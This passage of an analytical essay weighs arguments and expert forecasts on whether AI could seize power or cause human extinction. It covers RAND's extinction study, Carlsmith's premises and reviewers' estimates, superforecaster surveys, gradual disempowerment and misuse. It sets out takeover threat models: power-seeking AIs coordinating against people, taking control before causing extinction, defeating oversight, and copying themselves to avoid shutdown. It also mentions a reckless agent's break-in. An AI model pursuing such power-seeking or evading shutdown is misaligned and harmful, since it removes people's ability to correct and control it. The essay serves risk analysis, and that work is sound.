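Karnofsky's estimate is rough, but his conclusion would hold even if it were much too high. If each copy cost a hundred times as much to run, there would still be several million of them, enough to staff dozens of Manhattan Projects. His argument depends much more on the copies working together against us. He explicitly assumes this in order to ask whether they could win, and he thinks a balance of power between companies wouldn't help if all the companies' AIs took the same side. But if they didn't, millions of equally capable AIs would be guarding our banks and looking for the hostile ones. His argument therefore supports step 6 well if steps 3 and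 4 are true of most AIs, and less well if only a few have gone wrong.

Grace and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to, because they have different scenarios in mind. Grace accepts that AIs would probably absorb information and coordinate better than people, and that they might take power in the long run. But she is describing a modest number of somewhat superhuman AIs that work for human owners, while Karnofsky is describing a population of AIs comparable to ours that works for itself.

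Kruel's point about factories is still somewhat persuasive. A hundred million copies of an AI can't make concrete set faster, and an AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon stop working. But these limits protect us better against extinction than against losing control, because an AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them obedient as well as alive.

### Could AI kill everyone?

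In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, investigated whether AI could cause human extinction. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to refute it by working out how an AI might use three familiar dangers to kill everyone. They set aside whether an AI would want to do this, so the study addresses step 6 in its most demanding form.

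| Method | What the team found | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everybody, irradiate all farmland or raise as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs | Probably not |
| Engineered diseases | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000; a combination of diseases might come close to 100%, but isolated groups would survive unless the AI hunted them down | Possibly |
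| Carbon dioxide | People could move to cooler places, even the poles | No |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | A few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable | Yes, if the AI could get them made in secret |

The last row comes close to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling these gases "a true extinction threat", though the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in releasing them. The report also considers combinations, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors' towns, and warns that a small remaining population might not survive the next natural disaster.

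To succeed by any of these methods, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid detection, and the ability to keep running after people were gone. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident, but he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

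*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligence might find methods RAND didn't consider, and that it would probably take control first. Taking control may not require killing many people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI in control of the world could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction.

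A commenter objected that this reply changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. But the reply bears on extinction too. An AI that already ran the world would control the physical systems and have nobody to hide from, which would remove two of the hardest obstacles to causing extinction. The Dutch example is less convincing. The German army was already inside the country, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI would have to defeat everyone to be safe, which is harder, but then nobody would be left to reverse the result.

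Vermeer's claim that extinction must be deliberate also seems weaker if an AI has already taken over. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, by felling their forests or bringing rats to their islands. Most of those species lived in only a few places, so they were much easier to wipe out than we would be. But an AI that ran the world's industry for its own purposes could alter the whole atmosphere as a side effect.

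Extinction and loss of control are therefore separate questions. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether extinction would follow.

### When is a catastrophe permanent?

Engineers use failure-mode analysis to work out how a machine could break and what would stop each fault from spreading. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a looser version of this to civilisation, without estimating any probabilities. They argue that a catastrophe and a permanent loss require separate explanations. One of their sequences runs roughly like this:

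1. AI starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People try to intervene and fail.
5. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
6. People fail to preserve or rebuild what they need for recovery.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

Evidence for one stage is not evidence for all the later ones. If an engineered disease killed half of humanity, survivors with seeds, tools and functioning governments could still rebuild, so the harm would end at the fifth stage. Whether it went further would depend on things like food stores and spare parts for power stations, which have little to do with how clever the AI was.

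Sienicki and Sienicki also define a "capability–control gap", *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, where the first term stands for what AI can do and the second for people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than our control. They stress that nobody has a common scale for the two, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed. If there were such a scale, and control's lead over capability fell from 40 points to 30, the gap would have widened by this definition, but people would still be in control.

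The fifth stage may be enough for serious global harm. RAND's figure of 800,000 survivors illustrates how much an AI would have to do in the last two stages to cause extinction.

### What does Marcus deny, and by when?

Gary Marcus objects to a version of the argument with both an extreme conclusion and an early date. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, as Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that scenario. His position on the steps is fairly easy to pick out:

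- Machines are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be, so he accepts step 2 if it has no deadline.
- He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". This is a dated objection to steps 3 and 4.
- Even if machines had the motive and the intelligence, and nobody unplugged them, he has never seen a good explanation of how they would annihilate the species. This is an objection to step 6 with extinction as the conclusion.

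He thinks people who predict extinction know very little about how wars work, and he finds the account of humanity's end in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing. A defender can answer that we can expect a chess program to win without knowing its winning move. That answer is reasonable when the contest has no time limit, but it is weaker for a deadline of 2030 because physical preparations take time. For example, an AI that chose RAND's greenhouse gas scenario would have about four years to arrange the production of hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas without anyone noticing.

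The objection is weaker against Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by 2036, and weaker still against a forecast for 2100. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marcus writes that he disagrees with Coxon "around timing". He also thinks AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. Someone could agree with him about all of this and still expect AI to cause a global catastrophe later in the century.

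### What harm can AI help to do now?

Biology and computer security provide some mixed evidence about present dangers. Hong et al. (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn just anybody into a competent virologist. But a trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year out of date.

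Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The trial doesn't contradict this example, because it tested ordinary novices and he was exceptionally determined. An estimate of the danger has to account for the rare person who would spend years on the project.

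Researchers using OpenAI and Google models discovered two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the fixes came out on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

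The PHP case raises the probability of step 6 somewhat, because a hostile AI could use flaws like these to get money, computers and hiding places. In this case, though, defenders found the flaws first. The biology and PHP evidence is directly relevant to what people might do with AI, but it shows little about what a superintelligence could do.

### Routes that skip steps

Misuse, gradual disempowerment and accidents could each cause global harm without an AI trying to take over. These other routes raise the total risk above that of a takeover alone, and they require fewer of the six steps.

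| Step | Misuse | Gradual disempowerment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI | Not needed | Needed, or something close to it | Not needed |
| 2. Far more capable AI | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 3. AI with long-range goals | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 4. Goals that conflict with ours | Not needed, since a person supplies the harmful goal | Not needed | Not needed |
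| 5. People do not stop it | Others fail to stop the user | People fail to reverse the trend | Nobody catches the error in time |
| 6. It overcomes resistance and does lasting harm | The user must be able to do great harm | The loss must last, but there may be little resistance | The error must do great harm |

### Misuse by people

A program that designs diseases or finds flaws in software can be dangerous even if it is good at nothing else and perfectly obedient. One of the best reasons to reject step 4 is that training might make AI do as it is told, but obedience would not prevent harm if a terrorist or a dictator were giving the orders. Developers can train a model to refuse such orders, which helps as long as the user can't get around the refusals or obtain a model without them.

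Very few people want to kill millions of others, so the danger depends heavily on how many of those few have the ability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly disease if they could. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. If one in a thousand of them has the necessary skill, probably at most one person could do it. If AI gave the skill to one in ten, eighty people could. Defenders would have AI as well, which could reduce the danger, but this kind of harm does not require AI to seek power.

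Misuse need not involve mass killing either. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. With enough obedient machines, a ruler would not need their consent. This could cause serious and lasting harm even if every machine had exactly the goals its owner intended.

### Losing control little by little

Kulveit et al.'s 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Each decision to hand work to AI could be sensible at the time. A company that lets AI set its prices may earn more than one that doesn't, and a director who keeps overruling the AI will have to explain the resulting losses.

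The changes may also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to workers, and companies with that much money can influence what the government does. None of this requires an AI to plan it, have long-range goals or have vastly superhuman ability, and there may never be a day when people realise they have to resist.

One objection is that people would still own the AIs. Grace expects the proceeds of AI's work to go to human owners, which is a good reason to doubt that AIs themselves will grow rich and powerful. But ownership protects only the owners, and they can come to depend on systems they don't understand.

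We could also ask trustworthy AIs to warn us and help us keep control. This is probably the best hope, and slow change would give us far more chances to act than a sudden takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that delegation isn't the same as permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, practical alternatives, and institutions that can change the arrangement. This route to harm requires all of these safeguards to fail permanently. They might, if everyone who used them lost money to competitors who didn't. So anyone who dismisses a takeover because companies and governments will keep AI obedient still has to explain why those companies and governments would keep serving the rest of us.

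### Accidents without lasting goals

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The system had no goals or general intelligence, but it could have contributed to a nuclear war.

AI could cause the same sort of accident. RAND's team considered scenarios in which a government deliberately used AI in its nuclear decisions, or false technical data misled the people in charge. They didn't think the resulting war would kill everyone, and extinction by accident seems very unlikely without a takeover first. But a nuclear war would still cause serious global harm.

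Agents with short-lived goals can also cause accidents, such as the Mythos 5 break-in. The damage was small because the task was small and few machines were exposed. An equally reckless agent in charge of a power grid could do far more harm within hours.

Widespread use of the same model makes large accidents more likely, even if AI never seeks power. Suppose a hundred power companies each use software that fails badly on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, nothing goes wrong on most days, and more than three companies would almost never fail on the same day. If all hundred rely on one model with one hidden fault, they could all fail on the same day, about once every three years. Buying software from several suppliers would help, and so would keeping engineers who can run the grid by hand.

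## Which premises do informed people dispute most?

Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI each put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 2%, but they doubted different premises. The philosopher David Wallace saw only a 10% chance that anyone could build the necessary AI by then, but thought it would very probably do enormous damage if it was also hard to align. The other reviewer, an anonymous software engineer, saw a 90% chance that people could build it, but only a 10% chance of enormous damage under the same conditions. Rapid progress in AI should therefore worry Wallace much more than the engineer, even though their overall estimates are similar.

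### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith's argument is about AI that makes plans, understands what gaining power would let it do, and beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
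| Timelines: people can build such AI at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised programs may do the same work |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks worth using | 40% | 21% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
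| High-impact failures: some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Warning shots may make people act first |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI might create a good future |

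In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, but even if he had become certain of the first two, the total would only have risen to 9.9%. So he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or about scenarios that the six premises leave out.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His lowest and highest reasonable estimates gave overall probabilities of about 0.1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and he suspects that this affects his judgement. He also knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, because he was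 already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### Ten reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked a dozen people to review the report. Ten gave clear probabilities for at least five premises. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, who all appear in earlier sections.

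| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
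| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares of MIRI also reviewed the report but merged the later premises. He gave 85% to the premise about timelines, 95% to the one about alignment difficulty, and 95% to catastrophe if both were true, for an overall probability of about 77%.

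Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied, ratios between estimates matter more than differences in percentage points. Raising one premise's probability from 1% to 2% doubles the overall probability, while raising it from 90% to 91% hardly changes it. Thorstad's overall probability is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because his estimate for alignment difficulty is 400 times lower and his estimate for disempowerment is 80 times lower.

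Without Thorstad, the dispute is more evenly spread. For the eight other reviewers who gave all six numbers, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation in the products. Timelines account for a fifth, high-impact failures for a sixth, catastrophe for a tenth and incentives for almost none. The calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

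Informed people disagree about whether dangerous AI would give warning and how institutions would respond, as well as about AI itself. Ben Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected people to correct dangerous AI fairly easily, with the help of good computer security, control over chips and other AI, unless it improved explosively or deceived them for a long time. Soares expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that it could fail even if alignment weren't very hard. He also expected few warning shots, because he thought few AIs would be strong enough to do great damage but still weak enough for people to correct.

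Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the total risk of catastrophe at 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and a catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false. But to explain the gap, those other routes would have to make up about a third of his total, which is a large share to fall outside an argument meant to describe the main danger.

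### What the superforecasters thought

In September 2022, the company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, to assess Carlsmith's premises. They first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and other people joined in. Carlsmith compares their final answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The last column below shows the range of the middle half of the 21 original answers.

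| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 | Effect on the total | Middle half of first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | Multiplies it by 1.2 | 35–90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | Multiplies it by 1.1 | 70–95% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | Multiplies it by 1.45 | 39–70% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | Divides it by 2.6 | 5–50% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | Divides it by 8 | 1–29% |
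| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Divides it by 2.4 | 20–98% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% | Divides it by 25 | |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, enough to double his total. Their lower estimates for the last three premises brought their total far below his, and disempowerment alone accounts for about half of the reduction from those three. They also disagreed most among themselves about disempowerment, measured by the ratio of the 75th percentile estimate to the 25th. That ratio was 29 for disempowerment, 10 for high-impact failures and less than 2 for alignment difficulty.

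Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on this, at 14% and 10%. Including the fifth premise, permanent disempowerment, lowers the figures to 5.4% and 0.5%. Someone arguing only for serious global harm could therefore use either set of numbers, though the choice matters a great deal to someone arguing for permanent disempowerment. However, the 10% is the product of the superforecasters' median estimates, and few individual superforecasters would have given that figure.

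People also dispute the premise that losing control to AIs would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record is not much help. Aschenbrenner thought that the values of AIs nobody had managed to correct might differ only slightly from ours, and perhaps be better. Tarsney thought it plausible that people in such a future should have given the AIs power in the first place. Someone who counts any involuntary loss of human control as a disaster can ignore this premise.

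The superforecasters' answers also depended on how Good Judgment asked. When they estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. When Good Judgment told them to assume that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. The later date explains some of the increase, but probably not all of it, since they had thought permanent disempowerment so unlikely.

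Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" towards the forecasters' estimates because their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already expected them to be less worried. But he reasoned that their lower estimates had to reduce his confidence, since higher ones would have increased it.

### Answers that progress has overtaken

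The superforecasters gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, and four of the original 21 gave Carlsmith's timelines premise 15% or less. More recent forecasts have also become outdated quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

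AI now does some kinds of scientific work better than the best human experts, and companies run huge numbers of agents that make plans. It is less clear how well these agents understand power. Still, few people would now give the timelines premise a probability of only 10%, and it would be odd to doubt that companies have reasons to build such systems. The table shows the result of treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other answers unchanged.

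| | Product of original answers | First two premises certain |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Anonymous engineer | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Wallace's estimate rises more than tenfold and becomes the highest in the table. The superforecasters' estimate hardly changes because they had never relied much on slow progress, and the gap between their estimate and Carlsmith's widens from a factor of 25 to 34. Progress in AI has settled much of the dispute over how fast AI would advance, but it has not resolved the main dispute.

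The reviewers might not keep their other answers. Wallace doubted that developers would teach AI its goals by a method as crude as training data, and he suspected that people couldn't build an AI without understanding its motives. Developers have built very capable AI through training without understanding it well, so his 30% for alignment difficulty may now be too low. Carlsmith's 40% made some allowance for fifty years of research on the problem, but there may be much less time.

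### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask the question the other way round. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of their two premises, either that AI will become extremely powerful or that it will then destroy us. They describe two ways in which each could fail and raise a difficulty for every one:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. But AI has kept improving with more computing power, and may start to improve itself.
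- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But the ban would have to last for thousands of years, although every country and company would gain by breaking it. It is also hard to say where allowed AI ends and forbidden AI begins. A really safe ban might have to cover all machine learning, or even programming languages.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us. But it may compete with us for scarce resources, and it would have reason to resist people who planned to control it.
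- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy them. But every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human operator or an off switch.

Oversight is difficult largely because it must work for so long. If the chance of a fatal failure is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in 2,000 years is 86%. An optimist can reply that AI will help make AI safer, so the yearly risk will shrink, perhaps fast enough to keep the total low. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times as new abilities appear, and they expect developers who have a safe system to use it as a starting point for a more powerful one.

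They multiply the four chances of failure, just as Adelstein did with his five ways of escape, and try this for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
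| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper gives this as the ratio of their chances of survival, but those differ only about threefold. These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and count as destruction a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

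Cappelen and colleagues think strong optimism is unreasonable and the risk is at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. To put the risk below 5%, an optimist must then give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of saving us if neither plateau does. Cappelen and colleagues consider that a strong claim, but Adelstein would readily accept it. He gave ordinary training and better alignment methods a 70% chance each, which makes 91% together before counting any oversight. So the disagreement is about how hard alignment is.

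Their list also helps people decide what to do, because the routes to survival can interfere with one another. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is hurt, so nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. If a ban is our best hope, people should prepare to use any accident to win support for one. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm itself and may not lead to a ban. A person who expects alignment to work has much less reason to allow accidents for the sake of a ban.

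### Eight weeks of argument

People may disagree so much because they haven't listened to each other. A participant in an earlier forecasting tournament on existential risks complained, in a comment under Carlsmith's post, that their group had barely argued. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do better. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

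| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

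Hardly anyone was persuaded, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited a change outside the study, saying that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

The third line shows that step 1 of the working form was not in dispute, even in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way (step 2), how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction (step 4), how well society would respond (step 5) and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone (step 6). The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The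 sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps.

The last two lines suggest that much of the dispute is about timing. The groups were four centuries apart on when AI would take over the leading role, yet their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. But the thousand-year question also used a broader definition, so the close forecasts don't quite show that the groups agreed about the eventual outcome. The question about 2100 counted only extinction or a nearly permanent collapse of civilisation. The thousand-year question also counted the death of half of humanity and very low human well-being, and it covered misuse. We can't tell from the study how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the broader definition.

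The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they identified was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory, while the worried group cared most about results in alignment research. The same news may therefore affect one side much more than the other.

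### Newer and larger surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives answers collected in May and June 2026. The institute asked the panel about a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, under two assumptions about AI progress. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, while if it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

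| AI causes a catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which links steps 2 and 5. They disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before so many people died. AI progress since June has made the slow scenario hard to believe, so the right-hand column is probably closer to what the panel would say now. Progress could still fall short of the rapid scenario, though.

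Forecasters were much less doubtful about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI with goals of its own. As with Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters expected serious trouble but doubted that it would grow into the worst kind.

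The largest surveys of AI researchers collect only an overall probability of catastrophe, not a probability for each premise. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys reports that in 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance to human extinction or something similar. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts answers that it asked in four ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is a fair reply to the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but all four versions asked for the probability of something close to extinction.

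The answer format can affect estimates even more than the question's wording. A commenter under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. Researchers and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the format may affect them much less. Still, a median of 5% is weak evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1%, though it is better evidence that many people who work on AI don't regard the danger as absurd.

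### What follows from a low total?

Someone who accepts a low total probability can reasonably reject the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but can't conclude from it that every premise is doubtful. The superforecasters put the total at 1% or less, even though they thought it more likely than not that AI that doesn't seek power would be much harder to build than AI that does.

Extremely low totals are also very sensitive to doubt about the analysis behind them. If Thorstad allowed a 1% chance that his analysis is mistaken and Carlsmith's original 5% is right, his total would rise to about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times his own figure of about 0.00002%. To stay near 0.00002%, he would have to be almost certain that his overall approach is right.

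A low total doesn't mean we can ignore the risk. Adelstein finds his own 2.6% alarming, and one of the sceptics in the eight-week study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both are far too high.

Even a small risk justifies precautions with few drawbacks, such as inspecting powerful models before release, but the size of the risk matters when a precaution could itself do serious harm. A 1% chance that 60% of the world's eight billion people die amounts to 48 million expected deaths, and a 25% chance amounts to 1.2 billion. A measure that halved the risk would save 24 million lives on average in the first case and 600 million in the second. Suppose the measure is a long halt to AI research, which would cause 100 million deaths by delaying new medicines.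 The halt would save more lives than it lost if the risk were 25% but not if it were 1%, at least counting only people now alive.
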